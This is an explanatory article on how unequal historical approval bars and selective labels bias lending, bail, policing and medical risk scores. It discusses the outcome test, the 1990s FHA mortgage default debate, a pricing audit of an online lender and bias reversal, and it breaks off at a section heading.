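# Disparate benefit of the doubt: how unequal approval policies bias the data behind risk scores

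## How approval decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Disparate benefit of the doubt biases the data that lenders, courts and other institutions use to build risk scores. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan or return to court, based on the outcomes of past cases. In lending, those outcomes exist only for applicants who were approved. If loan officers approved doubtful applicants from one group more readily than those from another, the repayment records cover a broad range of people from the favoured group but only a narrow, heavily screened range from the other. A model fitted to these records can misjudge either group, even if every record is accurate.

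The file for a 2012 application to LendingClub, an American company that arranged personal loans online, contained the amount requested, the purpose of the loan, and the applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio, years in employment, state and first three digits of the postcode. If LendingClub issued the loan, the file eventually also showed whether the borrower repaid in full or defaulted. If it rejected the application, that outcome was never recorded, so an analyst who later trained a model of repayment could learn nothing from the case.

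Most applications have no recorded repayment outcome. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, counted 390,644 applications in the company's public data for that year. Of these, 53,367 became loans with a known outcome, including 8,644 defaults, and the other 337,277 were rejected. About 84% of the recorded borrowers repaid, but the share of all applicants who would have repaid could be anywhere from 11%, if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 98%, if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the rejected applicants. The 46% of applicants with credit scores below the company's minimum of 660 received no loans, so any estimate of their repayment rate depends entirely on such an assumption.

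### Notation

X is the set of features the lender recorded, and A is the applicant's group, defined by a trait such as sex or race. Z is the past decision, with Z = 1 if the historical policy (the rule or practice then in force) approved the applicant and Z = 0 if it did not. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for repayment. T = 1 marks the target population, which is everyone the lender will use the new model on, usually all applicants. This notation and the term "disparate benefit of the doubt" come from *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018).

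Y can be interpreted in different ways for people who never got a loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats it as what would happen if the lender granted the loan, so a rejected applicant is either creditworthy or not, though nobody will find out which. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows another interpretation, in which repayment is defined only for people who receive loans. Any claim about creditworthy people whom a lender rejected depends on D'Amour's interpretation.

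Group membership can be missing too. American lenders are not allowed to ask about race or sex on most loans other than mortgages. So when Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an online loan platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, they used the platform's estimates, based on applicants' names, of the probability that each applicant belonged to a given group.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

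Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply for a loan, and the historical policy approves only high scorers. A model gives half of them a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. If the scores are accurate, 450 of the high scorers and 250 of the low scorers are creditworthy, 700 people in all.

| Quantity | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model's estimated probability of repayment; higher is better | An applicant at 0.9 has nine chances in ten of repaying |
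| Threshold | The score above which the new model approves | A threshold of 0.6 admits the 500 applicants at 0.9 |
| True base rate | The creditworthy share of all applicants in the group | 700 of 1,000, or 70% |
| Observed base rate | The creditworthy share of those whom the old policy approved | 450 of 500, or 90% |
| True positive rate | The share of creditworthy people whom a rule approves | With the threshold at 0.6, 450 of 700, or 64% |
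| Equal opportunity | The same true positive rate in every group | A rule that approves 64% of creditworthy women must approve 64% of creditworthy men |

The true base rate of group a is P(Y = 1 | A = a, T = 1), and the observed base rate is P(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = 1). If Ŷ = 1 means approval under the new rule, the true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, T = 1).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the equal opportunity criterion and explains it with loans. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The criterion does not require equal approval rates, either overall or among people who would default. A lender can meet it by keeping its existing score and setting a separate threshold for each group.

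However, the lender needs to know the true positive rates to choose those thresholds. Hardt and colleagues assume that it has data on the decision, the group and the true outcome together, but a lender with repayment records only for approved applicants lacks this data. In the example, all 450 creditworthy people on record score 0.9, so a threshold of 0.6 appears to approve them all. The measured true positive rate is 100%, but the real rate is 64% because the records leave out the 250 creditworthy people who score 0.5.

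### Selective labels

In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier human choices determine which outcomes are recorded. Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, and the defendants judges release are not a random sample.

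Medical researchers identified a similar problem much earlier and call it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, so an estimate of diagnostic accuracy based on those patients can be wrong for everyone else.

Repayment data can show where loan officers were too lenient, but not where they were too strict. D'Amour recalls consulting, as a graduate student, for a microlending company that wanted to see whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the model rejected an applicant the officers had approved, the company could check whether the borrower had defaulted. When the model approved an applicant the officers had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment data to check. A lender that hopes to widen access to credit needs those missing outcomes.

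Many analysts analyze only the approved applicants, as though they were the whole population. Credit scorers call this the "known good-bad" approach. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn that testing a model this way can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), citing their work and a 2023 paper by Chien and colleagues, states more firmly that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

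### Missing at random and private information

How much damage the blanks do depends on what the old decision-maker knew. The favourable case is the one statisticians call missing at random: given the recorded features and the group, approval was unrelated to whether the person would repay. Formally, Z is independent of Y given X and A, so that

P(Y = 1 | X, A, Z = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, A).

Among applicants with the same recorded information, those who got loans repay at the same rate as the rejected ones would have. An analyst can therefore learn a correct score from approved applicants alone, at least for the kinds of applicant the lender sometimes approved. But base rates and true positive rates measured on approved applicants are still distorted. In the example above, the measured true positive rate was far off even though the scores were accurate.

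The platform that Coots and colleagues audited comes close to this case. Software alone made every approval and pricing decision, and the auditors had all the risk variables it used. An analyst with only some of those variables could not make the same assumption. Even an analyst with all of them would be missing some outcomes, because the platform recorded repayment only on loans that applicants accepted. Safer borrowers often turn down an approved loan for better terms elsewhere, and Kallus and Zhou identify this kind of self-selection as a way the assumption can fail.

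The unfavourable case arises when past decision-makers used private information, meaning information they did not record. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender whose automated system decided every application from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, a loan officer has met each applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision with the system's recommendation available. The officer may hear how the business is going, whether relatives would help in a bad month, or why there was a lawsuit. Of two applicants with identical data, the officer approves the one with the convincing answers, and approved applicants then repay more often than rejected applicants with the same data would have. This lender does make its officers write down their reasons, but in free-text comments, which the researchers had to code before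 they could analyse them.

What loan officers learn in conversation may help predict repayment. In *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) studied an experiment in which a bank began paying some of its loan officers by the volume of loans they made. Those officers relied more on the hard data in the file. Defaults on their loans rose by 24% although the recorded characteristics of the approved loans did not change, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power. The extra defaults were therefore due to something not recorded in the file. Some of them may have come from new applicants whom the scheme drew in, so the 24% probably overstates how much the officers' judgement had reduced defaults.

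Decision-makers' use of private information can affect the direction of the error as well as its size. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when decision-makers select on private information, harsher selection against a group can make the resulting model more favourable to that group. They call this bias reversal.

### What "disparate benefit of the doubt" means

Kallus and Zhou introduced the phrase "disparate benefit of the doubt" for a lender that in the past "dug deeper into the pile of creditworthy" applicants from one group than from another. If the old policy approved a group's creditworthy members even when their scores were low, the scores of those it approved are similar to the scores of all the group's creditworthy members. If it approved only those with high scores, the approved members' scores are much higher. The phrase refers to a difference between groups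 in how closely these scores match, and Kallus and Zhou prove that the difference can remain after a fairness adjustment made on the approved applicants.

Disparate benefit of the doubt is easy to confuse with a gap in approval rates. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, half with a score of 0.9 and half with a score of 0.5. Each group then has 700 creditworthy applicants, 36% of whom have the low score.

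| Historical policy for a group | Approval rate | Creditworthy people approved | Share of them with the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve half of the applicants by lottery | 50% | 350 | 36% |
| Approve a fifth of the applicants by lottery | 20% | 140 | 36% |
| Approve everyone at 0.9 and nobody at 0.5 | 50% | 450 | 0% |

A lender that ran the generous lottery for men and the stingy one for women would treat women badly. But because both lotteries approve applicants at every score level, the records would be equally representative of each group. Coots and colleagues mention a similar lender, which refuses a random subset of minority applicants, as a case of discrimination that their own comparison of loan profits would miss. If the lender instead ran the generous lottery for men and approved only high-scoring women, both groups would have the same 50% approval rate, but low-scoring women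 would get no benefit of the doubt.

Unequal approval rates can also reflect real differences in creditworthiness, as Coots and colleagues point out, so they do not establish disparate benefit of the doubt on their own. The disparity can occur even when all groups face the same approval bar (the lowest estimated chance of repayment at which the old policy approved anyone), because more of one group's creditworthy members may fall just under the bar and be denied.

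### The same structure outside lending

Kallus and Zhou list several other settings in which an earlier decision controls what goes on record:

- Bail: a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the defendant was free to do so.
- Police stops: a police force learns whether a pedestrian was carrying a weapon only if an officer stopped and searched that person.
- Child welfare: agencies train their risk models on the reports that caseworkers chose to take up, and not on those they screened out.

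Harsh treatment leaves a group with fewer records in lending but more in policing, because a loan is a benefit and a search is a burden. The few records of a group that lenders treated harshly come mostly from its safest members, while the records of a group that the police treated harshly include innocent people whom officers would have left alone had they belonged to another group. People to whom the police give the benefit of the doubt are not searched, so they do not enter the data. A child-welfare investigation is arguably a burden like a search, whereas release on bail is a benefit like a loan.

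### Selection and mismeasured outcomes

Selective labels are a different problem from label bias, in which the recorded labels are wrong. Rambachan and Roth give the example of police officers who fabricate evidence against Black pedestrians or ignore evidence against white ones. The recorded result of the search is then false, regardless of whom the officers chose to search. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines how such errors affect risk scores. A familiar example is using arrests to measure crime, since arrest records depend on where police looked as well as what people did.

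In the LendingClub file, by contrast, every "repaid" and every "defaulted" may be correct. Checking the 53,367 outcomes again would not help, because the problem is the 337,277 outcomes that do not exist. Data can have both faults, as police data probably do, but each fault needs a different fix. A lender with wrong labels has to measure repayment better, while one with selective labels has to find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, or make a defensible assumption about it.

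## How unequal approval bars change the repayment rates observed in each group

### Two identical groups under different bars

Suppose groups A and B each send a lender 1,000 applicants. In both groups, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with about 100 applicants in each tenth of the range. The scores are exactly right, so 60% of applicants who score 0.6 would repay, for example. The two groups are therefore identical, each with a true base rate of 50%. But the lender has historically approved members of group A who scored at least 0.4 and members of group B only if they scored at least 0.7.

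When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of applicants above a bar t is 1 − t. The lender therefore approved 60% of group A, with a bar of 0.4, and 30% of group B, with a bar of 0.7. Approved applicants' scores are spread evenly between the bar and 1, so their average is the midpoint, (1 + t)/2, which is 0.7 for group A and 0.85 for group B. Because each score equals the chance of repayment, these averages are also the repayment rates in the lender's records.

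| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval bar | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Applicants approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 420 | 255 |
| Observed repayment rate | 70% | 85% |
| Creditworthy applicants rejected | 80 | 245 |
| True base rate | 50% | 50% |

In the loan records, borrowers from group B default half as often as borrowers from group A, 15% against 30%, entirely because the two groups faced different approval bars. An analyst with only these records might reasonably conclude that B is the safer group. The lender turned away the low scorers in each group, so both observed repayment rates are too high, by 20 percentage points for A and 35 for B. Each 0.1 added to a group's bar adds five percentage points to its observed repayment rate.

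Even if scores aren't evenly spread, raising a group's bar removes the approved applicants with the lowest scores, so the average among those who remain cannot fall. This applies to one group under two different bars. Comparing two groups is harder because their scores may differ to begin with.

### Becker's outcome test

People investigating discrimination usually know a lender's results but not its bars, so they have to infer the bars from the results. In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed doing this by comparing the repayment rates of accepted applicants in each group, which economists call the outcome test. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain his reasoning in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Even if minority applicants are less creditworthy than white applicants on average, those accepted by a lender that applies one standard should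 repay at the same rate as the white applicants it accepts. If they repay more often, the lender has probably been accepting only exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants.

The benchmark test, an older alternative to the outcome test, compares approval rates and misleads when the analyst can't adjust for real differences in creditworthiness. The outcome test seemed to avoid this problem because a borrower's repayment reflects everything the lender knew about them, including what the analyst can't observe.

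In the running example, the outcome test correctly identifies group B as the one that faced the higher bar, because B repays at 85% and A at 70%. The interpretation is reversed for a burden such as a police search. If searches of one group turn up contraband less often, officers may have searched its members on weaker suspicion.

Becker's argument is about marginal borrowers, those who were only just approved. Their chance of repaying equals their group's approval bar, which is 40% in group A and 70% in group B. But loan records give average repayment rates for everyone approved, most of whom were well above the bar. The averages therefore depend on both the bar and how each group's scores are distributed above it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

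Simoiu and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving traffic stops. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell the types apart. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They then find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. An analyst using the outcome test would conclude that the officers searched black drivers too readily, although they held everyone to the same standard. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give a lending example with smooth score distributions, in which a common approval bar of 50% produces repayment rates of 71% in one group and 64% in the other.

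### How equal repayment rates can hide unequal bars

The error can also go in the opposite direction, as when the same group A is compared with a new group, C, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so that nobody in it is nearly certain to repay. The average score among group C's approved applicants is halfway between its approval bar and 0.8.

| Group and bar | Approval rate | Observed repayment rate |
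|---|---|---|
| A, bar of 0.4 | 60% | 70% |
| C, bar of 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| C, bar of 0.5 | 37.5% | 65% |
| C, bar of 0.6 | 25% | 70% |

When groups A and C face the same bar, approved members of C repay less often, and an analyst using the outcome test would conclude that the lender favoured C. If C's bar is 0.5, C faces a stricter standard than A but still looks like the favoured group. The repayment rates match only when C's bar reaches 0.6. The lender then rejects members of C who have a 55% chance of repaying while accepting members of A who have a 45% chance, but an analyst using the outcome test would find no sign of bias.

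This case matters for policy because commentators have proposed using default rates to interpret unequal approval rates. The R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* argues that nobody can draw conclusions from unequal approval rates without the matching default rates. That warning is fair, but an analyst who knew that groups A and C had approval rates of 60% and 25%, and that both had a repayment rate of 70%, still could not work out the approval bars without knowing how the scores were distributed.

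The same search rates and success rates can fit opposite explanations. Simoiu and colleagues construct an example in which officers search 71% of red-group drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while for the blue group the figures are 64% and 44%. Red drivers appear to face discrimination on both measures, because they are searched more often and their searches succeed less often. The figures fit if officers search red drivers when the chance of guilt is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. They fit just as well if the bar for blue drivers is 25%, which would mean that blue drivers face the discrimination. In that second case, officers can tell guilty from innocent drivers more easily in the blue group, so more searches succeed and many low-risk drivers are not searched. Simoiu and colleagues think this could easily happen, because innocent people who expect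 unfair treatment may act nervously around police and so become harder to distinguish from guilty ones.

Their remedy, the threshold test, estimates the bars and the score distributions together, using differences between police departments to separate them. They applied it to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality made the ordinary outcome test misleading there. But the method must assume a particular mathematical shape for the distributions, and Gaebler and Goel object that its results are sensitive to that choice.

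### Combining approval rates with repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler remedy that needs only each group's approval rate and repayment rate. They prove that if one group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than the other, it must have faced a higher bar. This holds as long as the group's share of the applicants at each score either never falls or never rises as scores increase. In practice, this means that one group is consistently safer across the whole range of scores.

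The proof assumes, for contradiction, that group B's bar was no higher than group A's. If B is the safer group, its approval rate would then be at least as high as A's. If B is the riskier group, its approved members would repay no more often than A's. Either way, B could not have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than A, so an analyst who observes both can conclude that B's bar was higher.

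The running example passes easily because groups A and B each make up half of the applicants at every score, and B has a lower approval rate (30% against 60%) but a higher repayment rate (85% against 70%). For groups A and C, the method is inconclusive at all three bars because C never repays more often than A. This avoids a false finding of discrimination when the bars are equal, but it also misses the two cases in which C faced a higher bar.

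The condition can fail when lenders can separate good risks from bad much more easily in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which both groups face the same 50% bar. Lenders approve 38% of one group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. They approve 50% of the other group, and 62% repay. Applying the test here would lead to a false finding of discrimination. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in data on online loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately in all four. But they had to estimate the loan applicants' risk from the repayment records of people who received loans, so selective labels affect the check too. Using the test on 2.8 million police stops in California, they found evidence of widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

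### The mortgage default studies of the 1990s

The most public use of the outcome test was in a dispute over American mortgages. In 1992 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported that lenders were about 60% more likely to turn down Black and Hispanic applicants than comparable white ones, as Yinger recounts in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* (1996). Becker and several magazine columnists replied that the Boston economists should have looked at defaults. Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, but Becker wrote in *Business Week* that banks' minority borrowers should default less often than their white borrowers if the banks were holding minority applicants to a higher standard.

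Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, gave this argument its most careful form. They knew that raw averages could mislead, so they compared borrowers whose files looked the same. Their model assumes that a lender judges creditworthiness C from the characteristics in the file, X, and from something else that only the lender observes, ε:

C = Xβ + ε.

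The lender approves a white applicant if C exceeds some minimum F, but a prejudiced lender requires a Black applicant's C to exceed F + d. Among applicants with identical files, approved Black applicants must then have better values of ε, the lender's private information, on average than approved white applicants. They should therefore default less often. The test looks for this difference as a sign of a higher bar.

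The data covered nearly 220,000 mortgages made between 1987 and 1989 and insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that serves relatively risky borrowers. Berkovec and colleagues followed defaults until early 1993. They argued that prejudice elsewhere in the market would also affect these loans. If ordinary lenders wrongly refused some creditworthy Black applicants, they would turn to FHA loans and improve the repayment record of Black FHA borrowers.

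The results went the other way. Black borrowers had defaulted on 9.0% of their loans made in 1987, compared with 4.3% for white borrowers. Adjusting for about 100 characteristics of the loan, borrower and neighbourhood left a gap of about two percentage points. Results for other years were similar, and no other racial or ethnic group differed consistently from white borrowers. The files lacked credit histories, which the Boston study had found to be very important. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this omission might have inflated the effect of being Black on default by as much as 40%, but not enough to reverse it.

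In January 1995, American Banker's *Fed Study Challenges Claims of Loan Bias* quoted an American Bankers Association official who said the finding reaffirmed the industry's view that it did not discriminate. Berkovec and colleagues were more cautious, acknowledging that missing variables could explain the result and that their test would not detect discrimination that left the mix of accepted borrowers unchanged.

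### What the critics objected to

The main objection was that borrowers with the same file might differ in other ways. A lender can't tell, for example, whether an applicant has relatives who would help with the payments in a bad month. Yinger argued that if Black borrowers had fewer such resources on average, they could default more often even after clearing a higher bar. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, made a similar point about averages with a hypothetical set of applicants. In that example, discrimination in the form of higher minority bars for both FHA and ordinary loans raised the average creditworthiness of minority FHA borrowers from 32 to 45, still slightly below the majority average of 47.

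This is the same pattern as group C with a bar of 0.5. The higher bar raises observed repayment and the group's underlying risk lowers it, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Brueckner (1996), an outside commentator, worked through the algebra in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination* and likewise concluded that, once unrecorded characteristics can differ by race, higher Black default rates are consistent with both lender prejudice and its absence. He sided with the critics but noted that Berkovec and colleagues had already admitted most of the critics' points.

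Better data would not necessarily fix the method. Tootell, one of the economists behind the Boston study, explained why in *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (1993). In the running example, suppose an analyst knows every borrower's exact score and compares members of A and B who have the same one. Above 0.7, both groups have borrowers, and they default equally often at each score. Between 0.4 and 0.7, only A has borrowers, so the analyst cannot compare the groups. The analyst finds no difference in default rates even though B faced a far higher bar, because the unfair decisions were all rejections and default data omit rejected applicants.

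Berkovec and colleagues' test therefore depends on having most of the relevant information but not all of it. With too little, the comparison suffers from inframarginality, and with complete information the difference it is looking for disappears. In their *Response to Critiques* (1996), they answered that the problem was real but irrelevant, because an analyst who could observe everything would not need default rates. The lowest accepted score in each group would reveal the bars directly, as in the running example, where the analyst would read off 0.4 and 0.7. Ross, Galster and Yinger (1996) replied that real loan officers and institutions apply different standards, so even complete borrower data would not produce such clean cut-offs.

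Yinger also suspected that lenders foreclosed on Black borrowers faster. This would distort the results because the study counted foreclosures and similar outcomes, rather than missed payments, as defaults. Ambrose and Capone (1996), in *Do Lenders Discriminate in Processing Defaults?*, tested this on 137,090 FHA loans from 1988. Among borrowers at least 90 days behind, lenders foreclosed on 38.2% of minority borrowers and 37.4% of white borrowers, a difference that could be due to chance. They also waited about a month longer before foreclosing on minority borrowers. These findings largely rule out Yinger's suspicion. But Ambrose and Capone criticised the original study for failing to isolate borrowers near the approval bar, the group its theory was about.

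Berkovec and colleagues rightly noted that studies of loan denials also lack variables, and that the likely error there is in the opposite direction, towards finding discrimination that isn't there. In the end, the two sides disagreed less about the evidence than about how to describe it. Berkovec and colleagues concluded that the data did not support a finding of widespread prejudice. Ross and colleagues concluded only that discrimination, whatever its amount, had not raised the credit quality of approved Black borrowers enough to outweigh other differences in their risk of default. The narrower conclusion is safer because default rates cannot distinguish a slightly higher approval bar from an equal one.

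### Comparing profits in place of default rates

Default rates were a reasonable stand-in for profit in that market because, as Tootell noted, mortgage lenders charged most borrowers about the same interest rate. Becker's original idea was about profit, and because online lenders set a rate for each borrower, their loans make it possible to test for discrimination without relying on default rates.

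Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $100, and each borrower either repays in full with interest or pays nothing. To earn 8% on average, the lender must charge 13.7% to borrowers with a 95% chance of repaying and 27.1% to borrowers with an 85% chance. A group with many risky borrowers will default more often, but the higher interest offsets the losses, so every group returns 8% on average. Because every loan has the same expected return, the average loan is as profitable as the marginal one, and a group's average return is no longer misleading. If the lender overestimates the riskier borrowers' chance of repaying as 90%, it charges them 20% and earns only 2%. An unusually low return for one group therefore suggests that the lender has underestimated that group's risk and charged it too little interest.

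Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans taken out through an American online platform in 2019. For each group, they added up the money lent and the monthly repayments, then calculated the annualised internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent.

| Borrowers | Annual return | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
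| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% |

Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less, which suggests that these borrowers got favourable interest rates for their risk. Women paid too much relative to men. These results may understate the racial gap, because other research suggests that estimating race from names can hide part of a disparity.

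The test assumes that the lender wants the same expected return from everyone, but this platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, as a cautious lender would. Loans to a safe group could therefore be less profitable without being mispriced. Coots and colleagues checked whether Black borrowers and men were unusually safe, and found that both were among the riskiest groups, with high target returns and a large share of loan principal lost to default. The platform's policy should have made their loans slightly more profitable than average, so it cannot explain why they were less profitable.

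The gaps could also have arisen because Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the auditors used applications from 2021 to 2023 to predict what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. The same gaps appeared. This check is weaker because applicants accepted only 14.7% of the platform's offers, so the auditors had to use data from those who took loans to predict returns for the many who did not.

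### Where the pricing gaps came from

The remaining explanation was that the platform's risk model was miscalibrated, meaning its predicted default rates did not match the actual rates within each group. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables, which excluded race and sex. The substitute was accurate for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it clearly underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women.

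A substitute model might have faults that the real one lacks, so the researchers also looked at the interest rates the platform had charged. Borrowers whom a lender considers equally risky should pay about the same rate. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. These differences match the errors in the substitute model, so the platform's own model probably had them too.

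Adding race and sex to the substitute model removed the errors. Coots and colleagues predict that using this version would lower approval rates by about three percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by about 1.5 points for women. Interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. American law doesn't allow lenders to use such a model.

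It is less clear why a model without race and sex makes these errors. One explanation Coots and colleagues offer is that financial variables miss things such as help from family and friends, which may differ between groups with the same income and credit record. Bias reversal is another possible source, but the audit did not test for it. Other researchers have found that consumer credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers, so the pattern is probably not limited to this platform.

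Coots and colleagues say explicitly that the audit concerns prices, not approvals. If the lender in the running example charged interest according to risk, and its scores were accurate, every approved applicant in groups A and B would bring the same expected return, and the profits from the two groups would match. But group B's bar would still be 0.7 and group A's 0.4, and 245 creditworthy members of B would still have no loan. Pricing each loan for its risk solves the averaging problem, but it also removes the difference in returns that might have revealed the unequal bars.

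The predicted changes in approvals are uncertain for a related reason: the substitute model learned only from people who received loans.

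## When the score inherits the old bias and when it reverses it

Unequal approval bars distort a group's average repayment rate even when every score is right. They affect the score itself less, because it estimates the chance of repayment for applicants with particular recorded features rather than for a whole group. In the running example, 80% of borrowers who scored 0.8 repaid in each group, so a model trained on the approved applicants would still learn 0.8 for both.

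The same holds whenever outcomes are missing at random. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) argues that, under this assumption, a model trained only on patients who received a medical test gets closer to the correct risk as the data grow. The assumption can hold even when the decision-maker is prejudiced, as long as the prejudice is based only on the recorded features and group.

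The result also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, a condition called overlap, and that the model is flexible enough to fit the true relationship between features and repayment. In the running example, overlap fails for group B because applicants below its bar of 0.7 had no chance of approval.

### How private information reverses the bias

Suppose each group has 300 applicants, all with identical recorded features. A loan officer interviews them and can tell that, in each group, a third have a 40% chance of repaying, a third 60% and a third 80%. The officer records none of this, so the correct score for everyone is the average, 0.6.

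The officer's approval bar is 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B. In group A, the officer approves the 200 applicants whose chance of repaying is 60% or 80%, and 140 of them repay. In group B, the officer approves only the 100 applicants whose chance is 80%, and 80 of them repay. A model trained on these loans scores group A at 0.7 and group B at 0.8. Both scores are too high, and group B gets the higher one even though it faced the stricter bar.

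Rambachan and Roth prove that this happens generally. Their main version concerns police searches, where Y = 1 means that a pedestrian is carrying contraband. An officer sees the recorded features X, the group A and some private information U. The officer gains 1 from a successful search and loses c on every search, and a prejudiced officer gains an extra τ from searching a Black pedestrian. A prejudiced officer therefore searches white pedestrians whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians whose chance is at least c − τ. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, meaning that the decision-maker judges everyone's risk correctly but acts as though one group brought an extra penalty or reward.

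To follow the proof, let m(x, a) be the true chance of contraband among everyone in group a with features x. Let V be the amount by which a person's private information raises or lowers that chance. If the officer's cut-off is t, the officer searches a person when m(x, a) + V is at least t. A model trained on the searches therefore learns

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a, Z = 1) = m(x, a) + E[V | X = x, A = a, V ≥ t − m(x, a)].

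The first term is the correct answer and the second is the error from selection. Across everyone with the same features and group, V averages zero, so its average among the people with the highest values cannot be negative. Lowering t brings in people with smaller values of V, so the error shrinks or stays the same. Prejudice lowers t for Black pedestrians and leaves it unchanged for white ones. As τ grows, the risk the model assigns to Black pedestrians therefore falls or stays the same, while the risk for white pedestrians does not change (Theorem 1). If officers are so prejudiced that they search every Black pedestrian, the selection error for that group disappears.

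Corollary 3 covers decisions that confer a benefit, such as hiring or lending, where prejudice raises the cut-off to c + τ. The selection error then grows with prejudice, and so does the predicted chance of repayment. In both settings, more past prejudice against a group makes the model more favourable to it. But the model also becomes more accurate about that group in policing and less accurate in lending. In the example, the error is 0.1 for group A and 0.2 for group B.

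Conversely, a lender that gives a group extra benefit of the doubt can produce data that make the group look worse than others, as Rambachan and Roth note for affirmative action. If the officer had approved all 300 members of group B, the model would have learned the correct score of 0.6 for them, which is lower than group A's inflated 0.7.

The theorem compares one group under harsher and milder treatment, and does not establish which of two groups will score higher. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) does compare two groups in its bail example. It argues that because discriminatory judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release are lower risk than the white ones, and a model learns this. As with the outcome test, whether the released Black defendants are lower risk depends on the distribution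 of risk as well as the bar. Suppose the interviews had sorted group B into chances of 50%, 60% and 70%. Under A's bar of 0.5, the officer would have approved everyone in B, and the learned score would have been 0.6. The harsher bar of 0.7 raises B's score to 0.7, which is only equal to A's.

### How selection weakens the recorded features

Selection on private information also makes good and bad files look more alike. Suppose there is a second, stronger type of file, whose holders have repayment chances of 60%, 80% and 100%, again in equal thirds. The correct scores are 0.6 for the weaker file and 0.8 for the stronger one. With an approval bar of 0.5, the model learns 0.7 and 0.8, which halves the difference. The officer approved applicants with weak files only if they interviewed well, but the model's data doesn't include the interviews, so these applicants' repayments raise the score for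 all weak files.

In medicine, this effect can be strong enough to reverse a useful predictor. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blocked artery by catheterisation, an invasive procedure they perform on only some patients. When the ECG looks normal, they tend to catheterise only patients whose symptoms or blood tests worry them. Catheterised patients with normal-looking ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease.

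*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* reports results for three such models, which researchers trained on catheterised patients to predict whether doctors would later reopen or bypass an artery. The measure is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death or another serious heart event within 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

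Part of that drop could come from the change of outcome, since doctors never checked the untested patients for blocked arteries. Another comparison supports the selection explanation. Models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still scored 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. More data from tested patients would not help. In a simulation, even a model given the exact risk among tested patients failed on the untested ones.

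### The choice of label

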